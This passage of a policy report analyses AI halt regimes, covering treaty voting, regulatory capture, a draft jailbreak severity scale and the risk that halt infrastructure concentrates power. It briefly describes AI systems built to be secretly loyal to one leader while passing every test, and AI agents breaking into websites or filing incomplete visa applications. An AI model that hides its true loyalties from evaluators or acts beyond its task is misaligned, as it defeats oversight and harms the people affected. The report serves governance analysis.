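**Deadlock.** Rivals may fail to agree just when an AI system is spreading out of control. If a short stop starts by default, they don't need to agree in the first few days. For longer disputes, Aarne and Petrie suggest separating chips used for research from those that serve customers. If the governments couldn't agree on new rules, the research chips would stop but hospitals and banks would keep their AI services. This requires chips that can distinguish research from other work, which would be technically very difficult in early versions.

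A country that keeps losing votes might also leave. Aarne and Petrie calculate when a country would benefit from leaving. Suppose each of two rivals values winning an AI race at 1.5 times the present balance of power, and a race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. They treat losing as no better than catastrophe. A country then gains from breaking the agreement only if it has at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. If it values victory at twice the present balance, a 56 per cent chance is enough. The agreement is therefore fragile if either government thinks winning would bring it great power. MIRI's draft requires a year's notice and makes a departing country give up or disable its large clusters, but a government that wants to race is unlikely to comply willingly.

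The United States and China could use a two-member council to keep other countries behind in AI. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the technical body can exempt some training runs from the limits if neither country vetoes it. Other countries can suggest amendments, but the Council can ignore them. Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can work without these two countries, that a small council can act faster, and that it can add members later. These are reasons to give both countries seats, but not to let them favour themselves. The treaty should make every exemption available to all members under the same published test and let any member appeal to judges from outside both countries.

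**States without a seat.** Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one approver's vote. But a hundred governments with different interests might struggle to agree on how to cast it. Smaller states would gain more from the right to demand an inspection without first winning a vote, which the Chemical Weapons Convention gives every member. They also need a minimum amount of computing that no council can switch off, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. Taiwan is a special case because it makes most of the world's AI chips but China claims it as its territory. The IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under an agreement that includes the United States, and MIRI's draft proposes copying this arrangement.

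**Authoritarian members.** By joining the treaty, a government that jails its critics would gain influence over foreign companies and access to foreign researchers. Leaving China out would avoid this, but a halt that excluded the country with the second-largest share of AI computing would probably fail. To limit what any member gains, the treaty can allow votes only on chips and training runs, not on what a model may say. MIRI's draft promises asylum to whistleblowers, but it allows a government to supervise interviews with its own researchers, which could frighten anyone who wanted to report that government. Researchers should be able to choose an interview without their government present, preferably abroad.

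### Where the US-China dialogue stands

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not to give each other any power over it. After a summit in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one says "super intelligence" instead of AI. The Greek news site InfoCom noted that neither government had said which incidents would justify using the channel, what information they would share or when it would open.

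On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the channel was still being set up. He also expected the two countries to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release.

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes experts who expect the two countries to create a way to notify each other of incidents, but not to reach a comprehensive agreement on governing AI. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consulting firm, suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could trigger a warning. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other.

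The dialogue doesn't assign any of the four decisions. A warning would not oblige either government to admit inspectors, stop a model or keep it stopped. But if the two governments agree on a list of incidents to report, a later treaty could make those incidents grounds for demanding an inspection.

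## Keeping stop rules from protecting the leading companies

A halt can help the leading companies even when the rule is the same for everyone and no official wants to favour them. The company with the best product on the market can keep selling it while development stops, but a company about to overtake it loses its chance. Leading companies that profit from a halt have a reason to ask for an unnecessary one, or to prolong it.

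### How a rule can favour incumbents

Compliance costs weigh most on small companies when every company has to pay the same amount. Suppose audits, sealed logs and round-the-clock staff cost every covered developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $40 million.

The exact level of a threshold can also decide a company's future. If a start-up plans a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations, a cap of 10^26 would stop it but a cap of 1.2 × 10^26 wouldn't, although nobody can show that the danger begins between the two. A threshold that affects only the leading companies today will also affect the companies behind them later. Ansari reports that the computing used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, while the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations has no formula for automatic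 adjustment. If its computing grows at that pace, a company that now uses a tenth as much as the leaders will reach their present level in about 20 months.

Regulators may approve models already in use, because withdrawing them would disrupt customers, but demand new proof from later models. This protects the companies that released first.

The tests can favour the companies whose engineers write them, even when the engineers mean no harm. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the result. For example, engineers at a company that runs its model in its own data centres might write a test that requires filters on every conversation. A company that lets people download its model would fail that test, because it can't enforce filters on the copies.

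Finally, a company can trigger a stop by reporting a competitor, as Amazon appears to have done in June with its report on Anthropic's model. Competitors know the technology, so regulators need their warnings. But even a true report can mislead, because a company that tests only its rivals' models will find faults only in those models.

### A frozen market

Suppose the leading company earns $1 billion a month from a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and a challenger earns $200 million a month from a weaker model. The challenger is using 20,000 chips to train a model that will be as good as the leader's current one, and is halfway through the six-month run. The leader's next model is nine months away. The government then bans training above 10^26 operations for a year, but lets companies keep selling models already released.

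The table compares this halt with three alternatives over the year. The figures are illustrative and based on the assumption that each company collects data from its users in proportion to its sales.

| Rule | Leader's revenue | Challenger's revenue | Leader's share of user data | Months until the challenger sells an equal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | $9.3 billion | $5.1 billion | 65% | 3 |
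| Training halt; released models stay on sale | $12 billion | $2.4 billion | 83% | 15 |
| The same, but the cap binds everyone's next version, counting all earlier training | $10.8 billion | $3.6 billion | 75% | 15 |
| Training halt; models above the cap leave the market | $4.8 billion | $4.8 billion | 50% | 0 |

Without a halt, the two companies split monthly sales of $1.2 billion equally once the challenger catches up, and the leader wins back three quarters of the market when it releases its next model. The halt prevents both changes, so the leader earns $2.7 billion more and the challenger earns $2.7 billion less.

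The leader also gets 15 months instead of three without an equal competitor, which it can use to sign long contracts and recruit the challenger's researchers. It can move its training chips to serving customers. The challenger has fewer customers, so its 20,000 chips might stand idle, which would cost about $350 million over the year at $2 per chip-hour. The halt also hurts the leader, because its next model is a year late too, and a foreign company outside the halt could overtake both.

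In the second row, the challenger can still train a better model below the cap. But the leader can improve its model with small training runs on its customers' conversations, so the table assumes the gap stays the same. The rule in the third row removes that advantage by counting all the training a new version has ever received. The leader's model has already used three times the permitted amount, so the leader can't release an improved version. The challenger can train a new model up to the cap, and the table assumes this raises the challenger's sales to $400 million a month after six months. The rule would need a small allowance for security repairs, or the leader's customers would be stuck with known faults.

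Withdrawing every model above the cap puts the companies on equal terms, because the leader has to go back to an older model no better than the challenger's. But under the table's assumption that customers then spend a third less, they lose something they would have paid $4.8 billion to use.

The choice between these rules should depend on the danger that justified the halt. If officials fear that attackers could use any model above the cap, the halt should also cover the leader's released model, even if its owner loses revenue. If they fear losing control of a larger model that nobody has built yet, the released model can stay on sale, but further training of it should count towards the cap.

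### What happened to competition under the GDPR

No government has halted all frontier training, so nobody has measured how a halt affects a market. The best measurements of a comparable side effect come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect on 25 May 2018.

For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg used software throughout 2018 to visit more than 27,000 popular websites repeatedly, posing as a user in France. They recorded which companies supplied each site with services such as advertising, hosting and visitor statistics. One week after the law took effect, the sites' use of suppliers had fallen by 15 per cent, and the supplier market had become 17 per cent more concentrated. Sites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, above all those owned by Google and Facebook. The increase in concentration did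 not depend on whether a site asked its visitors for consent, so the sites' own choices caused it.

By the end of 2018 both overall figures had returned to their earlier levels, although advertising was still 6.3 per cent more concentrated. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so sites may have stopped worrying about enforcement. Johnson and colleagues stress the figures for the first week because the industry was growing anyway and they had no clean control group for the longer period. They also had no price data, so they can't say whether the surviving suppliers charged more.

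*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), a working paper that hasn't been peer reviewed, reports much larger effects. It follows 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2 per cent. The number of new apps that became popular fell nearly as much, so the missing apps weren't just the bad ones.

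To estimate the harm, the researchers assumed that a developer launches an app only if its expected revenue exceeds a fixed development cost. The GDPR raised that cost and reduced revenue from advertising, so fewer launches were worthwhile. Since developers can't predict which apps will succeed, some of the launches they abandoned would have been hits. From this model, the researchers estimated that consumers lose 32 per cent of the long-run benefit they would otherwise have got from apps.

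Critics at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google had begun its first big purge of outdated apps at about the same time. On one day, more than a month before the GDPR took effect, Google's store lost 116,654 apps. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, showed no similar drop. The figure of one third is therefore an unreliable measure of the GDPR's effect. The critics also suggested that Google's stricter reviews may explain part of the fall in new apps.

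A survey in the same working paper avoids the problem of Google's purge. Of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. The law probably drove out some small developers, but nobody knows how many.

The app study applies poorly to frontier training. A single run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so an extra $20 million for compliance would rarely decide whether a company enters. The study is more relevant to small companies that rent chips or build products on other companies' models. A halt system should exempt these small companies wherever it can.

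The website study applies better to AI because it shows how customers choose suppliers when they are worried about the law. A bank that wants to use AI will ask which developer the government is least likely to stop. It may choose the largest, or the one on the best terms with officials, even if no one has ordered a halt. The concentration among website suppliers faded while regulators issued no fines, but customers might stay worried longer if officials had already shut down a well-known model.

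### What experts on AI policy fear

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define regulatory capture as an industry influencing policymakers and getting a policy that harms the public. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with experts in government, research and civil society, none of whom worked at the time for a company developing general-purpose AI.

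Most interviewees feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using rules to affect competition, and two of these doubted that it mattered. One said that developers weren't yet trying to create regulatory barriers because they hadn't turned their products into a successful business. That reason is out of date, since Bove reports that Anthropic has filed for a stock market listing. The other said that these barriers don't matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. This is a good argument about compliance costs, but it doesn't apply to a halt, because a challenger can't pay to get around a ban.

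A former congressional staffer described a subtler method, in which large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because this costs them nothing extra and forces competitors to match it. Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews pointed to agenda-setting, where companies steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss. Experts in ten interviews mentioned influence over academics, such as through funding or access to computing power.

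Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was already captured. The sample was small and made up of outsiders, so the interviews show what worried informed people but can't establish how often companies succeed. The newer *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) draws on news coverage of major AI events. The study identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles are good evidence that companies used a method, but weaker evidence that the method changed a law.

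These findings suggest that the leading companies' position on a halt system will change over time. While a halt is only a possibility, they will probably lobby to keep the power to order one weak, which makes a stop more likely to fail. Once they expect a halt, they will prefer one that leaves their own products on sale.

### The severity scale for jailbreaks

After the June stop, Anthropic began to draft a common way of scoring jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic published an early version with five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Scorers rate a jailbreak on four points:

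- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools that already exist;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily an attacker can find it.

The ratings add up to a provisional level. Scorers can raise it if they think the formula underestimates the risk, but they cannot lower it.

Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools provides some of the equal treatment that the June order lacked. The draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed this flaw before anyone knew of it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak today would score zero because every security scanner finds the flaw.

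Comparing a model with existing tools doesn't favour the leading company, because only the most capable model can give attackers something new. A follower whose model reaches the same ability a year later would get a lower score. But the result depends on which tools count as existing. If a powerful model is available only to its developer's chosen partners, scorers could argue for or against counting it, and their decision could determine whether a jailbreak of a competitor's model is rated as serious.

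The draft also suits Anthropic's side of the June dispute. Anthropic had found that weaker models could do what the jailbroken Fable did, so the June jailbreak would score close to zero on the first point. A zero there ends the scoring before anyone has to rate how many other attacks the jailbreak worked for, which is what had worried the government. A company that has just lost its best products for almost three weeks shouldn't decide alone which questions come first, even if it sincerely believes this order is right.

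The draft names no independent scorer. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave, whose nonprofit FAR.AI tests models for many developers, writes that without one, developers listen to outside testers but dispute how serious a finding is and set their own deadlines for repairs. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank, wants the US government to collect all jailbreak reports and assess their severity. That would remove the companies' conflict of interest, but officials who wanted to punish a company could then inflate its severity scores. A better arrangement would have an approved laboratory that sells no models do the scoring, and let the developer and the government each publish a reply.

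Smaller developers also have little part in writing such standards. Anthropic has invited other companies to join, but the partners it names are very large companies. So are the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body. Its director, Meserole (2026), told Congress that its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A start-up that joins after these companies have agreed on a scale will find it hard to get the scale changed.

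### Is safety advocacy a capture strategy?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation of capture in October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). He also blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving his post (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026).

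One reply to Sacks is that the limits fall mostly on the largest developers. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would at first apply only to costly systems at high-earning companies. Gomes observes that rules based on training compute work well for the companies that train the most advanced models but offer fewer ways to control smaller open models. Most start-ups would therefore be exempt from such rules. But Sacks was complaining about state laws, so this reply answers him only where those laws have similar exemptions.

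A company can also gain from a limit that applies to it. In the frozen market, the cap binds both the leader and the challenger, but the leader ends the year $2.7 billion better off. An analyst has to compare the whole market with and without a rule to find out whom it favours.

The motives of those who allege regulatory capture deserve the same scrutiny. Wei and colleagues question whether companies are sincere when they accuse others of capture and the accusation serves their own interests. Venture capitalists can also gain from lighter rules for the start-ups they fund.

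Anthropic's proposals are better evidence than anyone's guess about its motives. It has offered the government early access to test Anthropic's models, and it wants binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. A company that only wanted to hold back competitors would have little reason to offer that access. But equal rules can still favour the leader, and Anthropic's part in writing the severity scale gives it influence that smaller competitors lack. Sacks hasn't shown that safety advocacy is a pretext, but he is right that safety rules can protect the companies that ask for them. Designers should guard against this whatever the companies intend.

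### Safeguards

Thresholds should depend on the system instead of the company. The government can use training compute to choose which systems to test, and the test results to choose which ones to stop. Under the AI Kill Switch Act's revenue threshold of $500 million a year, a company that earned $400 million from its system would be exempt even if the system were as dangerous as a larger competitor's. Revenue should be used only to determine who pays for the tests, so that a start-up with a powerful model gets them free.

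A published formula can raise the testing threshold as the frontier advances, so that companies behind the leaders don't become subject to rules meant for the leaders. The computing cap in a halt shouldn't rise this way, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same amount of computing.

Everyone who writes or scores a test should disclose their jobs, shares and research funding from the past three years. Voluntary disclosure isn't enough. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a prominent paper on AI policy didn't disclose the company ties of five of its 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta and several founders of AI companies.

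Excluding everyone with ties to the leading companies would leave too few experts. Company engineers could instead propose tests, while people without a stake set the pass mark. Before adopting a pass mark, those people should run the draft test on all the leading models and publish the scores. A pass mark that spares only one company would then be easy to spot. In the longer run, Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, funded from outside the industry.

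Small developers and academics should have seats on the board that approves the tests. On a board of nine, large developers could hold two seats, small developers two, academics without industry funding three, and consumer and security groups one each. The public would have to pay the small developers and academics for their time, or only large companies could afford to send people who read the documents. Because small developers have their own interests too, the board should approve tests in advance and have no vote on individual stops. Two of Wei's interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former French official known as a critic of the technology industry, who co-founded the start-up Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption that would have covered it.

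A company that reports a danger in a competitor's model should have to run the same test on its own models within seven days and give the regulator the results. This rule would let the regulator act on an urgent warning at once, while preventing the reporting company from hiding the same danger in its own models.

The competition authority should receive every stop order on the day it takes effect. It would estimate who gains revenue, data and time, as in the table above but with the companies' real figures, and report before a judge first grants a 60-day renewal. Its findings could lead to conditions that reduce the leader's advantage without adding danger, such as a ban on exclusive long-term contracts during the halt or a cap that counts all earlier training, but they shouldn't end a justified stop. Britain's competition and privacy regulators set a precedent for such cooperation in 2021,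 when they acknowledged in a joint statement that their aims can conflict in digital markets.

Before the halt system takes effect, the authority also needs to record which developers businesses buy from, then repeat this every few months. Johnson and colleagues could detect the sudden shift towards Google and Facebook only because they had started visiting websites before the GDPR applied.

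## Judging whether a halt would concentrate power

A system could include every safeguard described so far and still leave one government, or a few people inside it, with AI that nobody else may build. To judge the system as a whole, a designer can imagine the day after a stop and ask who still has advanced AI, who can see everyone's computing, and who can allow work to restart.

### Four possible outcomes

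The answers depend mainly on whom the halt binds.

| Outcome | Who still has advanced AI | Who can see everyone's computing | Who can restart work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | Several companies and governments, which keep improving it | Nobody, though cloud companies see some of what their customers do | Nobody needs permission |
| A halt on private companies that exempts state projects | Companies keep their existing models; only the state moves ahead | The state | The state |
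| A halt that moves chips into a few supervised sites | Users of existing models, through those sites | Whoever supervises the sites | Whoever controls access to the sites |
| A halt that binds states too | Everyone keeps existing models; nobody moves ahead unless a state cheats | International inspectors | The member states, under the treaty's voting rules |

Without a halt, power stays divided only while several developers remain close in capability. Barnett and Scher doubt that private companies can stay in charge for long, because they expect governments to step in once AI matters for war. A country that rejects a halt may therefore end up with a state-run AI project anyway.

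Moving chips into supervised sites makes a halt much easier to check. Barnett wants every cluster above a certain size in a monitored data centre, where existing models could keep running unless they were catastrophically dangerous. To keep chips from spreading in the meantime, he would restrict sales to small buyers, who would rent computing from large cloud companies instead. But a university or newspaper could then no longer own the machines it depends on. Whoever ran the sites could watch its work and cut it off, and an armed faction would need to seize only a few buildings. Having several operators in different countries would reduce this danger, provided no single government could give orders to all of them.

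In theory, a halt that binds states divides power best, but it is also the hardest to verify. Barnett warns that governments may stockpile chips before a halt begins, keep them in military data centres or continue research in classified programmes. A government also cannot prove that it has deleted a model, because ordinary training leaves many copies and even the largest openly available models, at about one terabyte, fit on a single disk. Inspectors could at best stop states from training better models, so a country that was ahead when the halt began would probably stay ahead.

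One bloc could also hide an advantage in the hardware. Aarne and Petrie advise against letting one bloc design the licensing mechanism for another's chips, because a deliberate flaw might let the designer restrict those chips later. If both blocs supply overlapping parts, each can block the other's backdoors. Other countries would still have to trust the two blocs not to work together.

### What an exemption for the state would do

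A halt that exempts state projects can create a monopoly. Suppose a government stops all private training for two years but lets its own laboratory continue, starting from the same level as the companies. If the laboratory's computing power keeps doubling every six months, the recent pace at the frontier, it will be 16 times its starting level by the end of the halt.

The laboratory's algorithms would improve too. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest estimate, the laboratory would get nine times as much from each operation after two years. Its largest training run would then be worth 16 × 9 = 144 times the companies' last one. Without a halt, the companies would have advanced as well, and the gap might have stayed small.

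A secret laboratory might progress more slowly than this, since it would have fewer researchers and couldn't learn from millions of customers. But the halt would make staff and chips easier to find, because researchers at the companies would have less to do and the companies' training chips would be idle.

Exemptions like this are normal. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't mention government laboratories, but it would exclude them because it covers only companies that earn large revenues from their systems.

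Governments have a serious argument for exemptions, which is that a country that halts its own military research while its rivals continue may be left defenceless. This is a good reason to let the armed forces keep using existing models, and to seek an international agreement before halting state research. But it does little to justify calling a policy that exempts state research a halt, because if the danger is that developers lose control of a more capable system, a government laboratory can lose control of one as easily as a company can.

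### The argument that halt infrastructure makes tyranny more likely

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if an invention made mass destruction easy. In his main example, anybody can build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Among billions of people, a few would do it whatever the punishment, so the only general protection would be to catch every one of them in time. He calls a world "vulnerable" if its technology will at some point almost certainly devastate civilisation unless governments become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other. He leaves open whether our world is vulnerable, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it isn't.

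Bostrom imagines one form this policing might take, in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI checks the recordings as they arrive, and officers send the police or a drone if they see something suspicious. He estimates that the system would take less than 1 per cent of the world's income if the tags cost $140 per person a year.

Such a surveillance system would take years to build, while a new danger might leave only hours or days to respond. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, which is also the reasoning behind halt infrastructure. But he concedes that having the system on standby would make oppression more likely, because a later government could switch it on, a risk he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". The system could help a despot suppress a rebellion or an intolerant majority impose its views. If it served a world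 government, a harmful group that captured that government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. To reduce the risk, he suggests requiring permission from several independent parties before the system can operate, and letting officials see only the information they need. He does not say whether the protection would be worth the danger.

Bostrom's argument applies only partly to halt infrastructure, which monitors chips rather than people. A count of chips in a data centre wouldn't help a tyrant find dissidents, though a register of cloud customers might.

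Bostrom also distinguishes between dangers created by individuals and dangers created by governments, such as an arms race. Domestic surveillance does little to curb an arms race, and he thinks it could make one worse. A halt that exempts the state has the same problem, since it restrains companies while governments keep competing.

A newer version of the argument concerns power inside one country. A coup has always needed the help of many people, any of whom might refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways advanced AI could remove that obstacle. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. The head of an AI project could build systems that are secretly loyal to him but pass every test before the armed forces adopt them. Or a small group could get exclusive access to AI that is better than any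 human at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

Control over computing would make exclusive access much easier to obtain. A faction made up of a president and a few officials might proceed like this:

1. It orders a stop on private development, citing a danger that may be real.
2. It exempts its own project on grounds of national security and takes over the idle chips.
3. It uses the monitoring data to find other capable clusters and lets their licences lapse, including any that a court, an opposition party or a regional government relies on.
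4. It uses its better AI to do the work of officials who might have refused to help.
5. It refuses to let anyone else restart, so nobody catches up.

Each step gives someone a chance to stop the faction. Independent key holders can refuse to sign the order, a ban on exemptions blocks the takeover of chips, and a shared restart decision keeps the monopoly from becoming permanent. Step 4 also requires AI that can do these people's jobs without their cooperation.

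Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share their most capable systems with several independent institutions, and that governments buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. A halt can help with this by leaving released models available, so that judges and legislators can use the same AI as the president. If the halt withdraws those models because they are dangerous, the executive must give up its copies too, or it alone will have access to them.

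### The argument that a race concentrates power as well

Supporters of a halt answer that the alternative can also end with one ruler. In Barnett and Scher's scenario of an American national project, the government takes over AI development, keeps the results from other countries and races to build superintelligence. If the government succeeded and could control the system, it could shut down every rival project and perhaps force other nations to accept its terms, with no inspectors or votes to restrain it. Barnett and Scher also list a seizure of power by a small group within the country among the ways this project could fail.

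Barnett adds that waiting makes a halt harsher. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 chips or more, so for now inspectors can concentrate on large sites. But if the number of chips needed to reach today's frontier in the same time falls at the slowest rate he cites, about 120 chips would be enough after four years. At the fastest rate, three chips would be enough after two years.

The change would be more abrupt if someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model before the halt. A few chips are enough to run such a model, so monitors would have to find small clusters and check what each was doing. Officials would then watch university departments and small companies, which is much closer to the surveillance Bostrom describes. If copies were already circulating, Barnett thinks it might be impossible to contain them.

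The monitoring that an early halt needs is therefore less dangerous to freedom. Bostrom also suggests that calmly building a well-intentioned system might keep people from building a worse one in a panic, and so reduce the overall risk of tyranny.

### Which premises hold up

The first argument relies on the premise that halt infrastructure gives a government power it would otherwise lack. This is only partly true in the United States, where the government got Anthropic to take its models offline in June with one letter. But the letter worked only because Anthropic cooperated. Chip licences would add a great deal to the government's power because they wouldn't depend on a company's cooperation.

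It also assumes that AI can replace the people whose refusal would stop a coup, and nobody knows whether it can. Writing software is very different from running a police force or commanding soldiers who may disobey. If AI never becomes able to replace these people, a faction that controls the chips could do great economic harm but would still need an army to carry out a coup.

For the tyranny to last, its rulers would also have to keep control of the chip supply, because old chips wear out and rivals will build new ones. If chipmaking spreads in the 2030s, as Ansari expects, a government might still keep control at home by policing its borders, but it couldn't count on controlling the world.

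The opposing argument assumes that a race will have a single winner, which is just as uncertain. Barnett and Scher think a national project would succeed only if it kept its lead, avoided theft and sabotage, controlled its own AI and then turned its technical advantage into stable rule. If it failed at any of these, the race might instead leave several countries powerful or end in catastrophe. Even a project that failed to dominate other countries could damage democracy in its own.

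The claim that late measures would be harsher has better support, because it follows from how few chips a dangerous model needs. Estimates of algorithmic progress differ twentyfold, so the problem's timing is unknown. Barnett says that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance and concludes that governments should act early, but the same uncertainty means they could accept the risks of a halt system years before they need one.

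The least certain claim is that preparing in calm times would prevent a panicked reaction later. In 1978, the US Congress passed a law that set up a surveillance court. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush secretly authorised wiretaps without that court's approval, and Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks. The 1978 law did not stop either expansion of surveillance. But critics could judge the secret programme against it when newspapers exposed the programme in 2005, and the government brought the programme under the court in 2007. A law made in advance may therefore not prevent abuse in a crisis, but it can make the abuse easier to prove and reverse.

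On this evidence, a halt that exempts the state is probably worse for the balance of power than no halt, because it creates by law a single leader that a race might not produce. A halt that binds states is better than a race if inspectors can find hidden state projects, but nobody has yet shown that they can. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled AI system would kill everybody might accept any of these halts, even one that risked tyranny, but that judgement rests on the danger from AI and doesn't address the worry about power. Bostrom acknowledges the difference, since his argument about preventing catastrophe allows for a single superpower imposing its solution on everybody else.

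### Who holds the levers in the United States

No single American official has a complete halt system in late 2026. Several departments and companies have parts of one.

| Who | What they can see | What they can stop | Who can lift the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Export records and its own model tests | Access to a model, if an order like the one in June would survive in court | The Commerce Department |
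| Pentagon | How its suppliers' systems perform | Military purchases from a company | The Pentagon or a court |
| Justice Department | Evidence from investigations | Illegal conduct, through the courts | Usually a judge |
| Super Intelligence Force | Incidents that companies report to the government | Nothing on its own authority, as far as anyone has made public | Not applicable |
| Nvidia | Location and performance of chips in Fleet Intelligence | Future sales; it denies having a kill switch | Nvidia |
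| AI developers | Their own systems and customers | Their own services | The developer |

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. The name follows his executive order of 29 September, in which he told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows. The announcement, reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), puts four officials in charge: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.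 Neither list includes an official from the Commerce Department, which issued the June order.

Trump did not say what powers the Super Intelligence Force would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* noted. Under the charter described by the Wall Street Journal, the force must review how companies report breaches and hacks and recommend how the government can respond better under its existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the government's role, so its recommendations are due in February 2027. For now it is a coordinating group that advises the president.

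Clayton talks as if it were more than that. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), he says Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat" and the task force is considering compulsory incident reports. He also describes telling Anthropic to help repair the affected systems after its AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website. The demand was sensible, and he may not have needed legal power to make it. After the June order, few companies would refuse a request from someone who reports directly to the president.

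The force would be a poor choice to run a halt. Trump told it to keep America in the lead, and Clayton argues that being first will help the country handle AI's risks. Officials who believe this have a strong reason to exempt American state projects from any stop. And if companies had to send their incident reports to a group led by the intelligence director, he would learn about their weaknesses while advising the president on what to do about them.

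Trump's executive order tells officials to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence", according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. If Congress later used that definition in a law on stopping AI, it would determine which systems officials could stop, and whether those included the government's own.

The White House accord, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, gives officials no power to order a halt. It is voluntary, though Trump calls it "morally binding". The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor who works for the company can warn its board about a danger but can't order the company to stop.

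The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the task force coordinates AI cases and serves as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. It can ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an AI investigation or bring charges. Advance notice could prevent two offices from pursuing the same company over the same incident. It could also let political appointees protect a favoured company or encourage a case against an unpopular one. No evidence of either abuse has emerged.

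These powers are less divided than they appear in the table. The president can dismiss the commerce secretary, the attorney general, the defence secretary and the intelligence director, so all four would count as one under the rule proposed earlier for key holders. Only the courts, Congress and the companies can resist independently, and in June neither the courts nor Congress played a part before the models went offline.

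### A checklist for the whole system

A reader can apply these three checks to any draft law or treaty:

- **The halt binds whoever controls it.** Look at the definitions as well as the list of exemptions, because a law that covers only commercial developers leaves out state laboratories without saying so. Those laboratories should obey the same training cap and admit inspectors from outside their own government. The armed forces can keep using any model that remains legal for others.
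- **Different people see and stop.** The monitoring body should be able to report a violation but not switch anything off. Key holders should receive the evidence for a particular case but have no access to the continuous data. Neither group should appoint, fund or dismiss the other. The one-way rule for intelligence agencies that the UN adopted for Iraq should apply here too.
- **Nobody decides alone who may restart.** An official with that power could release his own project early and keep its rivals waiting. A restart should need the approval of at least two independent bodies, neither of which runs an AI project. When they change the cap or lift the halt, the new rule should take effect on the same day for every developer, including the state.

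## Making the powers expire and checking how they are used

A later president may want to use a halt system in ways its designers never intended. Lawmakers can make the powers expire unless a later legislature renews them, and can have outsiders check how officials use them in the meantime. American surveillance law has long used both methods. Its record is a better guide to the monitoring side of a halt system than to stop orders, because a company may not know it is being monitored but will notice an order to stop.

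### Three ways to end a power

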